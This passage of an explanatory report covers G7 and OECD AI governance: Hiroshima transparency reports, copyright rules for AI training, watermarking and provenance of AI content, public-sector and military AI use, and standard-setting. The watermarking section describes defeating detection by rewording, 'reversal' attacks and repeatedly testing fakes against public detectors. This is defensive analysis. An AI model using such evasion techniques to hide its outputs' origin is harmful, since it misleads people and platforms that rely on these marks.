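Bogen and colleagues found that the 24 reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest fell somewhere in between.

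These choices make even honest reports hard to compare. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable, saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Data Privacy and AI, a consultancy, used its report to describe how it advises clients. The two reports show what kind of business each company runs, but not which one handles AI more safely.

Two frontier developers would be easier to compare, though only up to a point. For example, when asked how it tests whether a model is ready to leave development, one company might answer that its own staff and outside specialists attack every major model before release. Another might answer that it has a rigorous process and link to its published safety policy.

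A reader would learn that the first company says it uses outsiders and that the second has a written policy, but not how many attacks succeeded, who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, or whether either company had ever delayed a model because of a test. The second company could also change its answer without updating the report, by rewriting the linked page.

The real reports had much the same weaknesses. Bogen and colleagues described most answers as "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. A third of the reports relied heavily on links. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller ones, because they could point to documents they had already published.

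The answers lacked detail partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do this?", which a company can answer truthfully with little more than a yes. For example, companies generally said they had policies on privacy but gave few details of how they kept personal information out of training data or stopped a model from revealing it.

### Does the framework reward good writing?

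As with the companies' safety policies, a well-written report can hide mediocre work, and a careful company that admits its tests often fail may look worse. Nobody checks the reports, so the framework could end up rewarding good writing. Bogen and colleagues similarly worry that readers and companies may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise. Some smaller developers had already mixed useful information with promotion in their reports.

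The OECD's closest reply is that the framework is meant to spread good practice, not to grade anyone. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, said that voluntary reporting can provide common reference points and reduce differences between national rules. According to the OECD's summary of the analysis, participants "strongly object" to ranking the reports because it could punish honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The summary gives its writers' views, not the OECD's official position. Researchers at the University of Tokyo heard similar objections when they suggested a scoring system in interviews with 11 participating organisations.

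This is a good argument against a league table. A company that lost points for admitting that a safeguard had failed would probably stop admitting such failures. But it is not a good argument against verification, because an auditor could confirm that a company had run the tests it described without comparing it with other companies. Verification would also help honest companies, because readers cannot currently tell their reports apart from exaggerated ones.

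Bogen and colleagues point out that participating companies may also resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their own practices.

Their own proposals would keep reporting voluntary but make it more informative. Each report would say which parts an outsider had audited, who did it, when, and what they found. Companies would also separate existing practices from planned ones and add some measurements. To make the extra work worthwhile, governments could count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems. This last idea seems especially promising because the reports would then have a definite reader in the official who has to choose between suppliers and can ask them difficult questions.

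Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's writers had joined Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. These ties are more reason to be careful with the study's praise for the framework than with its criticism, which doesn't particularly serve large companies' interests.

The study also included a survey with 110 responses. About half the respondents were familiar with the framework but not its details. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the respondents were probably more interested in AI governance than most potential readers of the reports. Awareness is presumably lower among ordinary business customers.

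CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability, but better reports alone would not satisfy it because it wants enforceable law. Its proposals include a duty to terminate any AI system that evades human control. A company's answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire could at most show whether it has a plan for doing so.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The OECD (2026) said it had tested the new version with organisations from seven countries. Model developers, application developers and deployers now get different questions, so that each can focus on its own work. The form is simpler for small firms and also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. According to Alliancy, the form has more closed questions, which organisations answer by choosing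 from set options.

The separate questions address one of the main complaints about the first version, since a firm that only uses somebody else's model no longer has to explain how it would have trained one. The closed questions make it easier to count how many companies claim to do something, but ticked boxes give even less information than vague paragraphs about how well they do it. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations with few resources, so that expectations for the main framework would not fall, but the OECD simplified the main framework instead.

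More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by the day after the launch, about twice as many as had reported in the first year. Many are French, including the consultancy Capgemini, the advertising company Criteo and RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. Japanese organisations had been the largest group in the first round. This suggests that companies respond to encouragement from governments with a stake in the process. If so, each new host can increase participation, but companies may stop reporting after the presidency moves on.

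Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are also on the list of pledges. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are not, although Anthropic and Google both reported in the first round. Companies don't have to pledge before they report, and one that has pledged may never submit anything.

The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for including reports in its next analysis, but this is not a deadline for taking part. It has since begun a series of articles on the new reports, starting with *Inside AI risk management* and then *Governing agentic AI*.

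### From managing risk to encouraging adoption

Canada, which held the G7 presidency in 2025, connected the Hiroshima process to economic growth. At Kananaskis in June, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity and launched a roadmap to help businesses adopt the technology. According to CAIDP, they planned to use the results of the Hiroshima process to "foster trust" as part of this effort. In Montréal that December, ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand and expressed interest in further uptake.

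The OECD now describes the framework in similar terms. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said that sharing practices would contribute to AI adoption across industries. The summits had also shifted in this direction.

Trust and adoption often go together, because a hospital is more likely to buy a diagnostic system if it knows how the maker tested it. But they can conflict. If the maker reported that its system fails on one patient in twenty, the hospital would find that very useful and might decide not to buy. If the G7 judges the framework by how much it increases adoption, the OECD will have less reason to ask for this kind of information.

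At the Evian summit in June 2026, under the French presidency, G7 leaders also commissioned work on frontier AI and finance and discussed trusted partners' access to American models. The Hiroshima code covers how developers should test and protect their models, but not which countries should be able to use them.

### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Japan has tried to win support for the process beyond the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of supporting governments. CAIDP counted 66 member countries and regions in March 2026, when the group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo and announced an action plan for the year.

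The Partners' Community, which began in February 2025 with 16 organisations, had grown to 38 by the same date. Its members include Google, OpenAI, the World Bank, SaferAI and CAIDP itself. They help the governments in the Friends Group to put the process into practice and encourage developers to submit reports. Most of the AI developers and deployers in the community had reported by the time of the Brookings study.

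The Friends Group gives the code much wider support than the G7 could alone, but governments have to do little to support it. The G7 has so far had more success recruiting governments than getting companies to report, with 66 members in the group and 25 reports by spring 2026.

The eligibility rule has made this harder than necessary. Under the first version of the framework, organisations based in 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, could not report because their countries met none of the OECD's conditions. The Emirati company G42 would presumably have been turned away, despite its promise of outside reviews. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the framework to organisations from every Friends Group country, which would require little from the OECD and would let some willing companies take part.

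## What have these processes settled about intellectual property?

They have settled very little. G7 leaders put intellectual property on the Hiroshima agenda at the start, and the code that followed includes a request that companies respect copyright. But G7 members still disagree about whether a company needs permission to train a model on somebody else's book, so the code leaves that question to national law.

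### Training and outputs

To train a model, a developer collects huge amounts of text, images or music, often by scraping, which means using software to extract material from websites automatically. Collecting this material involves copying it, and copyright gives owners control over copying even if no human looks at the copy. The developer therefore needs either permission or an exception in the law.

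The other part concerns what the model produces. If a user gets a model trained on a novel to print three pages of it almost word for word, those pages may infringe the novelist's copyright even if the training was legal. If the model instead writes a new story in her style, she will usually have no copyright claim, because copyright protects the particular expression and not the style.

Rights other than copyright are also involved. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, a summary of its research on scraping, lists database rights, trademarks, trade secrets and rights over a person's likeness, among others. An imitation of a singer's voice might violate one of these rights without copying any recording.

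### From the communiqué to the code

In May 2023, G7 leaders suggested that the Hiroshima talks could cover "safeguard of intellectual property rights including copy rights". The OECD then sent members a questionnaire and reported the answers in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Canadian parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca lists copyright among the top risks in that report.

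The texts published that October were milder than this ranking might suggest. The eleventh of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* has "intellectual property" in its heading, but the explanation below doesn't mention it again. It supports "appropriate transparency of training datasets" and tells organisations to comply with the law.

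The code of conduct, issued at the same time, is more explicit about copyright. Under action 11, the G7 encourages organisations to "implement appropriate safeguards" to respect privacy and intellectual property rights, "including copyright-protected content". But the code is weaker on disclosure. It says appropriate measures "could include transparency", without mentioning training datasets.

In practice, a developer has to do almost nothing new under action 11. It should obey laws that already bind it, and it can choose its own safeguards. A company that scraped a million photographs in a country that allows this, then added a filter against exact copies, could say it followed the code, as could a company that bought a licence for every photograph.

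The code mentions intellectual property in three other actions, two of which could protect developers as much as artists. Reports on incidents and risks should "safeguard intellectual property rights", and companies should guard against insiders stealing their trade secrets. A developer could use this wording to justify keeping its list of training data secret, making it harder for a photographer to find out whether her pictures are on it. The third, Action 8, only makes safeguarding intellectual property a possible research priority.

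### What companies report

The first version of the OECD's reporting form had one open question on how an organisation protects intellectual property, "including copyright-protected content". The OECD found that some companies let website owners opt out of scraping, while others relied on filters and contracts.

ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, gives a two-sentence answer on intellectual property in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It explains that Japanese law permits the use of copyrighted works for information analysis, and says it prevents outputs that resemble its training data by using an enormous volume of data.

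The legal point fairly describes Japan's exception, but the technical point is not very reassuring. More data may reduce the influence of an average work, but models can still memorise a text that appears many times in the data, such as the lyrics of a famous song. ABEJA does not report testing how often its model reproduces protected material.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces the open-ended answer with two sets of tick-boxes, one for outputs and one for training. Companies can report that they restrict outputs substantially similar to copyrighted works, filter results, or give creators a contact for complaints. For training, they can report that they have a copyright policy, do not unlawfully bypass technical locks, have controls against piracy sites, and respect machine-readable requests not to train on content.

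These are useful to know, but two of the other boxes contain arguments a company would make in court more than safeguards for authors. One describes data cleaning as part of a "transformative" process, and the other describes training as a "non-consumptive use", roughly one in which nobody reads or enjoys the work. Both terms come up in American arguments about whether copying is lawful. There is also a box for consulting an intellectual property lawyer, but none for licensing works or paying for them, although companies can add this under "other".

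The OECD published 35 reports between 2 October and 19 November 2026, more than in the whole first round. As in the first round, a tick next to "piracy controls" is only the company's own claim.

### The OECD's study of scraped data

The most detailed work on this subject under either process is the OECD's *Intellectual property issues in artificial intelligence trained on scraped data*, which the Global Partnership on AI approved in January 2025. It examines how scraping works, whom it affects and how different countries have responded. Dozens of American lawsuits involving scraping and intellectual property were pending at the time, according to the National Law Review's *OECD Report on Data Scraping and AI* (2025).

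Even the vocabulary was unsettled. *Paper on "data scraping" by OECD*, a post on an open-source forum, points out that the OECD study's definition of scraping differs from the EU's definition of text and data mining. Scraping means extracting data, while mining means analyzing it automatically. A firm that collects articles only to sell them to AI developers has scraped them but not necessarily mined them.

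The OECD put forward four measures that governments could combine:

- **A voluntary code of conduct.** It would have common definitions and separate guidance for data collectors and for those who use their data. A registry might help to monitor who follows it.
- **Standard technical tools.** Owners could use these to control access to their work, monitor contracts automatically and receive direct payments.
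- **Standard contract terms.** Owners and developers could start from a ready-made licence and change it as needed, with different versions for commercial use and non-profit research.
- **Awareness-raising.** Creators would learn how to protect their rights, and users of AI would learn about their responsibilities.

The OECD also suggested including the contract terms and technical tools in international codes of conduct, where they might have more effect. This would give action 11 some of the detail it lacks.

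The tools could help a small publisher that wants to sell its archive but cannot afford to negotiate with every developer. However, developers need some pressure to comply with them. Many websites already use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid, but the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that this relies on voluntary compliance. Technical barriers are stronger, but they can be expensive and interfere with how a site works.

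Contracts have a similar limit, because a developer that can legally copy an article for free has little reason to sign even a well-drafted licence unless it wants something extra, such as a clean archive or early access. The OECD's proposals would therefore work best where the law already gives owners a right to refuse copying, but they do not cover whether owners should have that right.

A later OECD paper compares scraping with other ways of getting data, including commercial licences, voluntary donations and open datasets, according to CADE's *OECD publishes polcy paper on mapping data collection mechanism for AI training*. The comparison helps developers choose between sources, but the paper also leaves the legal question to governments.

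### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris statement mentions intellectual property only once, as a subject for its "global reflection". Its signatories did not promise that creators would be asked for consent, paid or given information about training data.

Neither the New Delhi declaration nor the draft from the Council of the European Union mentions copyright, intellectual property or creators. The declaration's omission is a little surprising, because India was considering a major change to its copyright law at the time.

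In New Delhi, the companies promised to test their models in more languages. Improving the models in those languages will require more text and speech, but the promise does not cover how companies obtain that material or whether they pay for it.

### Why the texts stay general

National rules differ too much for a short common text to reconcile them. The table compares them using the example of a developer that copies an article from a public website to train a commercial model.

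| Place | Is the copying allowed? | Can the owner refuse? | Must the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Generally yes, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Generally no | No |
| EU | Yes, if access was lawful and the owner has not opted out | Yes, in machine-readable form | Only if it needs a licence after an opt-out |
| United States | Depends on fair use, which courts decide case by case | Only if the copying is not fair use | Depends on the same question |
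| United Kingdom | No general exception for commercial training | Yes | By negotiation |
| India (2025 proposal) | Yes, if access was lawful | No | Yes, through a compulsory royalty |

Japan's exception, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, dates from before the generative AI boom. It covers uses, including commercial ones, whose purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in a work, such as data analysis. It may not cover copying a database sold for data analysis, which Japan's cultural affairs agency has said could unreasonably harm the database's owner.

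The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine works to which they have lawful access, unless the owner has reserved the right. Research organisations can mine for scientific purposes even if the owner has reserved it. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its signatories promise to respect opt-outs, avoid piracy sites, reduce infringing outputs and receive complaints. The newer Hiroshima form has boxes for similar measures. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter.

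In the United States, judges weigh several factors to decide whether copying is fair use, including its purpose and its effect on the market for the work. In 2025, three trial judges reached different results on different facts. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a judge rejected fair use for a company that had copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge found that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta largely because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market, and he suggested that better evidence might win other cases. None of these rulings binds judges elsewhere in the country.

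In December 2024, the British government proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly, and by March 2026 the government no longer had a preferred option. Britain's existing exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research.

In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed that developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access but would pay royalties through a central body. Creators would be paid without having to find out who had used their work, but they could no longer refuse to let developers train on it.

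A G7 rule requiring permission for training would therefore contradict Japanese law, and a rule that nobody needs permission would contradict British law and prejudge the American cases. These conflicts explain the vague wording of action 11 better than a lack of interest does. Japan also chaired the G7 when the members agreed on the code, and it had little reason to give up one of the most permissive rules in the world.

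### What an international rule would have to decide

Rights-holders generally want consent, payment and information about what developers have used. They argue that companies are taking their work to build products that compete with them. They also argue that opt-outs wrongly put the burden on them. This argument is strong for individuals, because a photographer cannot add a machine-readable notice to hundreds of other people's websites that display her pictures.

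Developers reply that a model learns patterns from a vast number of works and usually doesn't republish them. They also say that finding and paying every owner would be impossible, and that strict countries would lose AI development to lenient ones. The difficulty of finding and paying owners is serious for millions of scattered web pages, but much less so for large publishers and record companies, several of which have signed licences with AI companies. A compulsory royalty like India's would avoid the search for individual owners, though somebody would still have to divide the money fairly.

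Drafters of an international rule would have to choose between these defaults, decide whether payment depends on consent, and specify which country's law applies. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a British case about an image generator, Getty dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. If the law of the training location applies, a developer can copy works in a permissive country and sell the model in a strict one. Applying the law of the place of sale instead could let the strictest large market set the rule for everyone.

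Courts disagree on whether a trained model contains copies. In the Getty case, London's High Court held in November 2025 that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the images. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised. The technologies, evidence and laws differed, so the judgments do not flatly contradict each other, but a common rule would have to cover both situations. It would also have to specify how similar an output can be to a protected work and whether the developer, the user or both are responsible.

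Nearly all governments have joined the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty. It permits exceptions in special cases if they do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its author. Japan and the EU both believe their exceptions meet this test, which shows how broadly it can be read. Governments would probably have to negotiate copyright law itself to reach a binding answer, and the G7 has not asked for such talks in the Hiroshima texts.

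Disclosure would be easier to agree on, since a government can require a developer to describe its training data without first deciding whether the copying was legal. The G7 supported disclosure in its 2023 guiding principles, and the EU now requires a summary. The newer Hiroshima questionnaire still lists publishing information about training data as one of several optional practices.

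## What do these processes mean by responsible use?

G7 leaders listed "responsible use" last among the topics they suggested at Hiroshima in 2023, and did not define it. The closest thing to a definition is the principle that ministers added that December, which mostly concerns digital literacy, training and sharing information about risks. Governments use the phrase to mean limiting deception by members of the public, adopting AI sensibly in public bodies and firms, and restraint by armed forces. Different officials handle each of these areas, and their progress has been very uneven.

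### Marking AI-generated content

The main measure against deception is action 7 of the G7 code. Where technically feasible, developers should mark their systems' output so that people can tell it came from AI. The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the user. Leaving out the user's identity protects somebody who makes a satirical picture of a minister, but it also means that investigators cannot use the mark to trace the person behind a fake. Developers should also try to offer tools for checking whether their system made a particular item.

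Companies mostly use two methods. One is a signed provenance record, which is attached to a file and describes its history. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When someone generates a picture, the software records how it was made, links the record to that exact file and signs it cryptographically. If anyone later alters the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches. Cameras can sign genuine photographs in the same way. In October 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera that does this.

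Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so a missing record proves nothing. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that platforms could deter people from removing records only by treating unmarked content as suspicious. Genuine pictures would then need records too, and people might not believe a witness who filmed a crime on an old phone. Even an intact record shows only who signed the file and what they claimed about it, and propagandists can produce valid signatures too.

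The other method is a watermark, which is part of the content itself. For an image, software changes the pixels in a pattern too faint for people to see, and a detector looks for that pattern. A watermark usually survives a screenshot better than a record does, but it carries less information.

Text is harder to watermark than images because it has no pixels to adjust. But a language model can often choose between several suitable words, and a watermark can slightly favour some of them according to a hidden pattern. A detector can find this pattern across hundreds of words, though not from a single choice. This method works poorly for mathematics, where the model has few alternatives.

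Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports test results that OpenAI published for its text watermark. OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts. On subjects such as psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and about 95% of passages of 400. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 17%.

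Even a 1% error rate is a problem when few texts come from AI. If a university checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens and ChatGPT wrote ten of them, the detector would catch nine or ten of those but also wrongly flag about ten honest students. It would probably miss any student who had reworded ChatGPT's text. OpenAI has sensibly limited the text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations for now.

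### Combining the two methods

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, recommends using both methods together. The watermark would contain an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the signed record, so a platform could recover the record if someone stripped it from the file. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success, but the study is fairly frank about the weaknesses. For example, it concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence records without secure hardware.

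Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. Somebody could take a real photograph of a politician accepting a bribe and make a trivial change with an AI tool, so that platforms label the whole picture as AI-generated. To counter this, the study recommends showing viewers which part of the picture was changed.

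If a detector is public, an attacker can also keep editing a fake and checking it until the detector finds nothing. Neither method works on content that the model's developer or user has chosen not to mark. Both methods are therefore much better at confirming the origin of content from people who cooperate than at catching people who are determined to deceive.

### What companies have deployed

The OECD found that most organisations in the first Hiroshima reports said they told users about AI through their policies or product design, but few had adopted technical marks. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists only three companies known to have deployed invisible watermarks as of September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon. Google uses its system, SynthID, to mark all the images its AI generates, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025).

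Adoption has grown since. OpenAI had attached C2PA records to its images since 2024 and added the SynthID watermark in May 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It also opened a public tool for checking images, and in July it extended the watermark and the tool to audio. If the tool finds no mark, OpenAI's systems may still have made the file. Kakao, a South Korean technology company, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, have also said they will adopt SynthID, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling*.

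Marking synthetic content is of little use to ordinary people if platforms ignore the marks. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 audit in which a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
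|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | Roughly 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025. Part of the remaining problem is incompatible formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that Meta marked its images with an older type of metadata, which Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC is the news industry body that maintains this format.

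Action 7 covers only what developers do with content from their own systems, so a platform that deletes another company's record when a user uploads a picture does not breach it. Action 10 encourages organisations to work on compatible standards for identifying AI content, which could eventually help.

Text watermarking shows the limits of voluntary action more clearly. In 2024, when the Hiroshima code had already been in place for months, OpenAI decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text after almost 30% of users in a company survey said they would use the service less if it did. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT text in the EU, where the AI Act now requires machine-readable marks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) connects the decision directly to the law. Anthropic had announced text watermarks in August for the same reason, but chose to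 apply them worldwide in its new models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*.

The EU's duty to mark content took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). A voluntary EU code on how to comply recommends both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and calls for signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027 (IPTC, 2026). The G7 code helped make marking a normal expectation, but where marking might drive users away, companies seem to have done it because of the law.

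### Advice for public bodies

The main G7 text on governments' own use of AI is OECD and UNESCO's *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), written for Italy's G7 presidency. It draws on a questionnaire that Italy sent to G7 members and combines advice with examples of what they already do.

The advice is sensible. Officials should start with the problem they want to solve and ask whether AI is the best way to solve it, instead of buying a system and then looking for a use for it. They should check the data, build a prototype, try it on a small scale with real users, and expand it only if it works. Throughout, they should monitor the system and involve the people it affects.

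The toolkit does not bind governments, but some of its examples describe rules that do. Before Canadian federal departments start using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions, they must assess its risks and publish the results. In France, a public body must tell people when an algorithm has influenced a decision about them. British government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence public decisions or deal directly with the public.

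Several governments also track how much AI they use. American federal agencies had listed more than 700 uses by September 2023. In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies and found that 37% had deployed AI. These figures show where governments use AI, but not whether it works or treats people fairly. OECD and UNESCO found that no G7 member reported having national policies and processes for auditing AI in the public sector. The only example of an audit rule in their toolkit was a New York City law on AI in employment decisions.

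### Small firms, workers and energy

The G7 has also worked on AI in small firms and in the workplace. In an action plan adopted in September 2024, labour ministers asked governments to support training, protect workers' rights and involve employers and trade unions when AI changes jobs. In 2025, leaders meeting in Canada launched an AI adoption roadmap aimed largely at small and medium-sized firms, promising them practical guidance and continued support programmes. Official statistics can show how many small firms use AI or how many workers have retrained, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government acted because of the G7, as the requests are too general to score.

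On energy use, the Seoul summit encouraged low-power chips, the Paris summit produced an observatory, and the New Delhi summit produced a voluntary playbook. Action 8 of the Hiroshima code calls for developers to manage "environmental and climate impacts" but not for them to publish their electricity use.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which runs the observatory, estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030. Its figures cover all data centres, including those that do little AI work. They are useful for planning power grids, but they do not show whether any particular company or government has kept a promise. The summit texts also contain no target to compare them with.

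### Military AI

The main summits have largely avoided military AI. Governments discuss it at separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in The Hague in February 2023.

At that meeting, governments issued a Call to Action urging states to make the responsible development and use of military AI a priority. The Blueprint for Action from Seoul in September 2024 added principles on international law, human control and accountability, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its text, Pathways to Action, has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, robust testing and training for personnel. Countries would also share information on how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security",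 as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported, so any defence ministry that prefers secrecy can use that exception.

| Text | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

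The totals for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), an international affairs school in Singapore. More than 90 countries attended in Seoul, so roughly two in three backed the text. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present backed it on the day. The total later reached 45, according to the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). That list includes every G7 country except the United States. India, Israel and Russia are not on it either.

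*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that several delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies, which made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements at all. This may explain the fall in numbers better than the wording does, since the principles are not especially demanding. Either way, it is a bad sign for the process that the two countries with the most advanced AI industries are now both outside it. RSIS considers it unclear whether there will be a fourth summit.

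The United States also presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at The Hague in 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. It is not legally binding either, but it is more practical than the Call to Action. Under the declaration, armed forces should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

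The first version also included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version left this out. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, outside any of these texts, that humans should keep control of those decisions.

Military promises are unusually hard for outsiders to check. A researcher can post a fake video and see whether TikTok labels it, but cannot find out how carefully an air force tested its targeting software. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is helping governments put the principles into practice, but this work does not include inspection.

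### A benefits office and its chatbot

An ordinary case helps show how much "responsible use" requires. Suppose a government benefits office buys a chatbot, built on a frontier model, to answer questions about housing support. When a widow asks whether she qualifies, the chatbot wrongly says no, and she never applies.

| Text | What it would mean for the office | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | Encouragement to tell people that they are dealing with AI, "where possible and appropriate" | Nobody, though the office could choose to report to the OECD |
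| G7 public-sector toolkit | Advice to consider alternatives, test with real users and monitor the results | Nobody |
| Seoul company commitments | Nothing; the model's developer assesses it for severe risks | Mainly the developer |
| Summit declarations | No specific duty | Nobody |
| Military texts | Nothing | Nobody |

The toolkit would be the most useful of these. An office that followed it would probably try the chatbot on real cases first and might well find the mistake. But an office that skipped the trial to save money would break no rule and could still describe its use of AI as responsible.

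The firmer duties come from national and EU law. In Britain, a central government department would have to publish a record of the chatbot because it deals directly with the public. In the EU, the provider must design it so that people know they are talking to a machine. The Canadian and French rules may not apply, because they concern administrative decisions and nobody made one in the widow's case. Where disclosure rules apply, she would learn that she was talking to software, but not that its answer was wrong.

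## How are international standards for trustworthy AI made, and what do they require?

International AI standards usually take about three years to write, and countries vote on the drafts. The best-known standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, but no minimum level of accuracy or safety for its systems. A benefits office could earn a certificate and still run a chatbot that sometimes misleads claimants. But an outside auditor would have checked how the office tests and monitors the chatbot, which nobody does under the declarations and codes.

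### Who writes them

The main body writing international standards for trustworthy AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Its parent committee, JTC 1, set it up at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, according to the *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Its members are countries, each represented by a national standards body such as Britain's BSI. Participating members must vote and can send experts to write drafts, while observing members mainly follow the work and comment. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat.

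SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO listed six published standards, 31 participating members and 16 observers. By April 2026, the subcommittee had published 45 standards, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a page from the standards retailer iTeh Standards. SC 42 also guides other committees that deal with AI in their own fields. More than 70 of them can read its documents, including those responsible for radiotherapy equipment, railways and lifts.

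The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, works mostly on networks and media. In July 2026 its standards director announced a group on how AI agents should prove their identity to the systems they deal with (Onoe 2026, *AI for Good 2026*). ITU also works with ISO and IEC on the authenticity of pictures, sound and video, the problem that watermarks and provenance records address.

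The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with more than 500,000 members in 190 countries. Engineers and companies take part in its standards work directly instead of through national delegations. Its best-known work on AI ethics, the IEEE 7000 standard, describes how designers can identify the values a system affects and turn them into technical requirements.

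The most widely used American text is the AI Risk Management Framework, published free in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Under its four functions, an organisation decides who is responsible ("govern"), works out whom a system affects and what could go wrong ("map"), tests for those problems ("measure") and then deals with them ("manage"). For the benefits office, measuring would include comparing the chatbot's answers with the decisions of experienced caseworkers.

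NIST, a US agency, wrote its framework without a vote by other countries, so it is not an international standard. It still influences international standards, and the final draft of SC 42's management standard refers readers to it. The US government can also change the framework on its own. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

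### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC follow a common set of procedures, which they revised this year (ISO/IEC, 2026). A new international standard normally goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start; at least five must also offer experts in a committee of SC 42's size | 12-week vote, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
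| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | Members comment and the group revises until the chair finds a consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
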